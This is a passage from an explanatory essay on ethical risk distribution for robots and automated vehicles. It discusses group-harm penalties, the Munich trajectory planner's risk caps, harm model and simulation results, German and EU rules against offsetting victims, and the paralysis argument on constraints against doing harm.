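total harm + α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β

Their motivating example has two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One picks its victims at random, while the other harms only members of one identifiable population. The average harm is 0.01 under both. Suppose the second policy's victims are the whole of one neighbourhood, β is 0.1 and α is 500. The neighbourhood's average harm is then 1, so the second policy scores 1,500. The random policy harms only about ten people in the neighbourhood, so it incurs no penalty and scores 1,000.

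The result depends on which groups are on the list. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it could include every set of up to five people. Any single victim of the random policy would then count as a disproportionately harmed group, so both policies would score 1,500 and the penalty would no longer distinguish between them.

If α is large enough, a policy that harms no listed group disproportionately always ranks above one that does. If every available policy disproportionately harms a listed group, as can happen in the transplant case, Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison depends only on the plain sum. The penalty is also the same whether a policy disproportionately harms one group or ten.

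Because the formula compares each group with the average, people who are barely affected can change the decision. In the earlier example, where a robot must trap one person or hinder three, suppose each person counts as a group, β is 0.2 and α is 10.

| People in the scene | Trap one person | Hinder three people | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only these four | 0.90 + 10 | 1.20 | Hinder three |
| These four and 96 others | 0.90 + 10 | 1.20 + 10 | Trap one |

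With four people present, an action that costs three of them 0.40 each raises the average loss to 0.30, so their losses are not far above it. With a hundred present, the average is close to zero and the same loss incurs the penalty. Conversely, an action that took 90% of everyone's options would incur no penalty, but a cap would forbid it.

### The Munich planner

Researchers in Munich built a planner for automated cars that combines a cap with several ways of sharing out risk. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a loop with four steps:

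1. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four validity levels, using checks such as whether the car can physically follow the path and whether the risk stays below a maximum.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level that contains any.
4. The car starts to follow the cheapest path, and the planner begins again.

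Risk again means probability times harm. The planner estimates the probability from a neural network's predictions of where each road user will be, which include a spread to represent uncertainty. It takes the highest risk at any moment as the risk of the whole path, rather than adding up the risks, because the collision probabilities at successive moments are not independent.

The harm model starts from how abruptly a collision would change a road user's velocity. For road user A, hit by B, the change is:

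Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos θ)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and θ for the angle between their directions. Suppose a car of 1,410 kg drives at 10 metres per second into a cyclist who is standing still and who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. A second formula converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

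H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people with and without a vehicle around them. The term c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury of at least grade three on a standard medical scale.

The model leaves out property damage, age and gender. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side look worse than those on the passenger's side. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) attributes this entirely to the driver's seat being occupied more often. The researchers corrected for this bias by making the two sides equal, so that the planner would not treat passengers as less fragile than drivers.

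The cap in the second step is the maximum acceptable risk. In one simulation, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with lorries approaching. The car overtook when there was no cap but stayed behind the scooter with a cap of one in ten million, although nobody had programmed a rule about overtaking. For this to work, the planner has to look far enough ahead. It could assess the danger properly with two seconds but not with one.

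If every path exceeds the cap, the planner considers them all and ignores comfort and progress until it finds an acceptable path again. This resembles the first rule in the table of fallback rules, because the choice doesn't depend on how far each person is over the cap. The remaining protection comes from the formula for the cost of risk.

### Four terms for sharing out risk

That formula has four terms. With n road users, where Rᵢ is the risk to person i, it is:

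risk cost = w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average difference in risk between two people) + w_M × (largest harm)^γ − (w_B / n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ

The first term represents total risk and the second represents equality. The third represents the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and the constant γ keeps it from outweighing the others. The last term concerns responsibility, where rᵢ measures how responsible person i is for the danger and is always below 1.

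The preprint repeats the first term as the last, so the two cancel out, but the surrounding text makes clear that the last term should contain responsibility. The division of that term by n comes from Geisslinger's thesis. With it, the first and last terms combine into (w_B / n) × Σ (1 − rᵢ)Rᵢ, so the planner gives less weight to the risk of a responsible person but never a negative weight. Without it, in a scene with five road users, the risk of someone with an rᵢ of 0.5 would have a weight of (0.2 − 0.5)w_B = −0.3w_B, and the two terms together would reward the car for endangering that person.

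Geisslinger uses three invented choices to show why he did not want to rely on a single principle. The last column applies the average weights from a survey he conducted, and its choices hold for any γ of at least 1.

| Option A | Option B | Total risk | Equality | Worst harm | All three, survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of harm 1.0 to one person, none to the other | 50% chance of harm 0.6 to each | A | B | B | B |
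| Certain harm of 1.0 to both | 10% chance of harm 0.1 to one person, none to the other | B | A | B | B |
| Certain harm of 0.6 to one person and 0.5 to the other | 50% chance of harm 1.0 to each | B | B | A | A |

Combining the principles avoids the absurd choice in the second row, where using equality alone would mean injuring both people as badly as possible. In the third row, the worst-harm term outweighs the other two because it does not account for the worse outcome being only half as likely.

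The survey asked people to make nine choices of this kind. After Geisslinger removed those who had answered too quickly, 247 participants remained, mostly young men from Germany. On average, their answers implied weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some weighting of the three principles fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. The principles therefore describe most participants' choices well, but the sample is too narrow to establish what society as a whole would accept.

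Responsibility is the most contentious of the four terms. A road user gets a higher rᵢ for breaking a traffic rule, for driving something heavy, or for having more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars and counting on them to stop. But a car may detect that someone has run into the road and be unable to determine why. The researchers concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, yet the planner would discount the risk to both.

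### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. They gave all the principles equal weight. They left out responsibility because the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react, so avoiding a collision was always up to the automated car. Among the hundred highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical planner's car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but the risks to others were much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

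In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the survey weights and with each principle alone. The table shows the total harm across all the simulated accidents. The column for other road users includes pedestrians and cyclists.

| Planner | Automated car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
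| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists, while the harm to its own car rose by 0.51. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, but he does not discuss the larger increase in harm to people in other vehicles. That harm, calculated by subtracting the harm to pedestrians and cyclists from the harm to all other road users, rose from 3.16 to 4.23.

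The terms meant to protect individuals contributed little. A planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for pedestrians and cyclists as one that included those terms (1.58 against 1.50), and slightly better overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting everyone's risk. Planning by the worst-harm principle caused more harm to pedestrians and cyclists than selfish planning did, even though the principle sounds the most protective. It makes the planner avoid the most severe possible accident even when doing so risks much more likely ones.

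The cap had a larger effect, reducing the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00 when the maximum was one in 100,000. A stricter maximum of one in a million raised the harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the accidents that slowing down or stopping can cause when the surrounding traffic does not react. The cap hardly changed how the harm was divided between the groups, so in these scenes it worked mainly as a general safety measure.

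Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, their objection is that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenes. Geisslinger's three choices support the second point. A weighted sum settles such conflicts but does not justify settling them one way instead of the other.

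Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the automated car's own viewpoint. In their 2026 simulations, which used scenes from the same public collection, a planner that considered only its own risk turned left at one T-junction before an approaching vehicle arrived. When the planner also estimated the other driver's risk, it waited. This method improves on the Munich planner's risk estimates, but the tests do not show how well a cap protects individuals, because the planner they used minimises an average.

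### What official rules say about weighing people against each other

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits offsetting victims against one another in its 2017 code, as well as using personal traits to choose between them. The commission says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that people involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not. A manufacturer may therefore choose a braking system because it injures fewer people overall, but may not program a car to swerve into a bystander on the pavement to save two passengers.

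Part of this is now law. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with autonomous driving functions to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban. Neither rule covers how to choose between one person and several.

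The European Commission's expert group, which reported in 2020, put less emphasis on such choices. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the group treated dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk and recommended shared ethical principles for doing so. It also asked that automated vehicles help correct the disadvantage of vulnerable road users, which is one reason the Munich planner has an equality term.

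Geisslinger argues that letting a benefit to one person outweigh a risk to another complies with the German code. This is plausible for small risks that everyone on the road shares. But the planner uses the same formula when a collision is nearly certain, and adding up risks of close to 100% amounts to offsetting victims. Somewhere between these extremes, permitted balancing becomes forbidden offsetting, but the formula has no threshold to separate them. To comply with the code, a designer would need a separate rule for near-certain harm, such as a ban on steering towards anyone who was not already in danger.

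Someone also has to set the weights and the cap. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set them and called for a consensus among all road users. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book by Paulo and Kirchmair which argues that the public will have to decide whom self-driving cars should save.

### Rights when harm is only possible

Side constraints, such as "do not crush Ben's leg", are simplest to state when the harm is certain. But a moving robot always has some chance of injuring somebody. If Ben's right ruled out any chance of injury, the robot could not enter the corridor, and nobody could drive a car. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that driving involves some remaining risk and that a planner refusing all risk would freeze. They point out that speed limits already reflect a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, though no authority has to state the figure.

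A right against risk therefore needs a threshold, but a threshold that applies to each move separately still lets risk accumulate. Suppose a car imposed the maximum permitted risk, one in ten million, in every two-second window for an hour, and the risks were independent. Over the hour's 1,800 windows, the risks would add up to about 0.00018. After a thousand hours, they would add up to 0.18. A fleet operator would need a second limit on how much risk the vehicles may impose over a year or on any one person living along their route.

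The threshold must also depend on how many people are in danger. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) imagine a button that brings a modest benefit but might kill one person, with a probability just low enough to ignore. You then learn that it might kill a million people with the same probability. Clearly you should reconsider pressing it, so no single probability can serve as the cut-off for every case. The Munich planner has a related weakness, because its cap applies separately to each person outside the car. The cap permits a path that exposes a hundred pedestrians to a risk just under the limit, just as it permits one that exposes a single pedestrian to that risk.

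Another approach is to permit a risky policy if it improves everyone's prospects in advance. Ordinary ambulances pass this test. They sometimes hit pedestrians, but each of us is safer in a town that has them. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the test permits too much, using an example adapted from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI makes it impossible to stop for a pedestrian if a larger number of patients on board would die as a result. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance raises everyone's chance of survival, but it seems wrong to run it.

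MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the purchase seems just as wrong if the town wants the ambulance for other reasons, or if the law requires all vehicles to drive themselves. This is their answer to the objection that the AI merely stands in for a human driver, who would not be allowed to run the pedestrian over. If they are right, a delivery company cannot justify a planner that sacrifices people like Ben just by showing that Ben's chances were better with the robots than without them. It also matters what the planner is programmed to do to him in the bad case, just as it matters that the ambulance in the example is programmed to drive on, while an ordinary one is not, even if it kills as many pedestrians.

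### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen use these cases in a wider argument about any morality with constraints on harming. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) defines the constraint in question as the view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen add that, on such views, the reason against harming someone is also stronger than the reason to benefit someone else by the same amount. They then argue as follows:

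1. Almost anything we do changes who will be born. Driving to the supermarket delays other people slightly, and a delay of milliseconds can change which child a couple conceives.
2. The people who exist because of our trip will go on to cause some deaths and prevent others. Over the centuries, these effects will far outweigh the ones we can foresee.
3. We have no reason to expect more deaths prevented than caused, or the reverse. But the deaths we cause count more heavily against the trip than the lives we save count in its favour.
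4. If we stay at home, just as many people may die, but we will only have allowed their deaths.
5. We should therefore do as little as possible.

The trip has been compared to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the roller gets a dollar either way. Someone who accepts the constraint should not roll.

MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that we should sit still, so we must give up some part of ordinary morality. A natural reply is that effects nobody could foresee don't count. They answer that probability alone can't separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, as the button case shows.

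Another reply is that we do not harm anyone if the harm results from other people's free choices. A counterexample is an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. The dealer does wrong even though someone else commits the murders and the dictator could have bought the weapons elsewhere.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* responds that moral judgement normally relies on a narrower idea of causing. We might blame the arms dealer, but we don't consider blaming every supplier whose goods made some murder possible. The author's parents caused the author's birth, but the mother's schoolteacher did not, even though a different child might have been born without the teacher. This reply has some force, because the dealer knows what the weapons are for and the driver on the way to the supermarket knows nothing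 comparable. It still needs an account of where causing ends, as does a designer who programs a planner to avoid causing harm.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to aim our actions at improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The good we then hope to do is as large and distant as the harm we might cause. They admit that this is extremely demanding, since we could justify doing little else with our lives.

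For a robot, the most useful objection to the fourth step is that staying still sometimes counts as doing harm, not just allowing it. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this but regard the case as unusual. Such cases are more common for machines in narrow spaces. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire, for example, harms the people it traps behind it. A planner that looks a few seconds ahead can predict the effects of stopping about as well as those of moving. A designer can therefore apply the same cap to both, so that the robot cannot satisfy it just by standing still.
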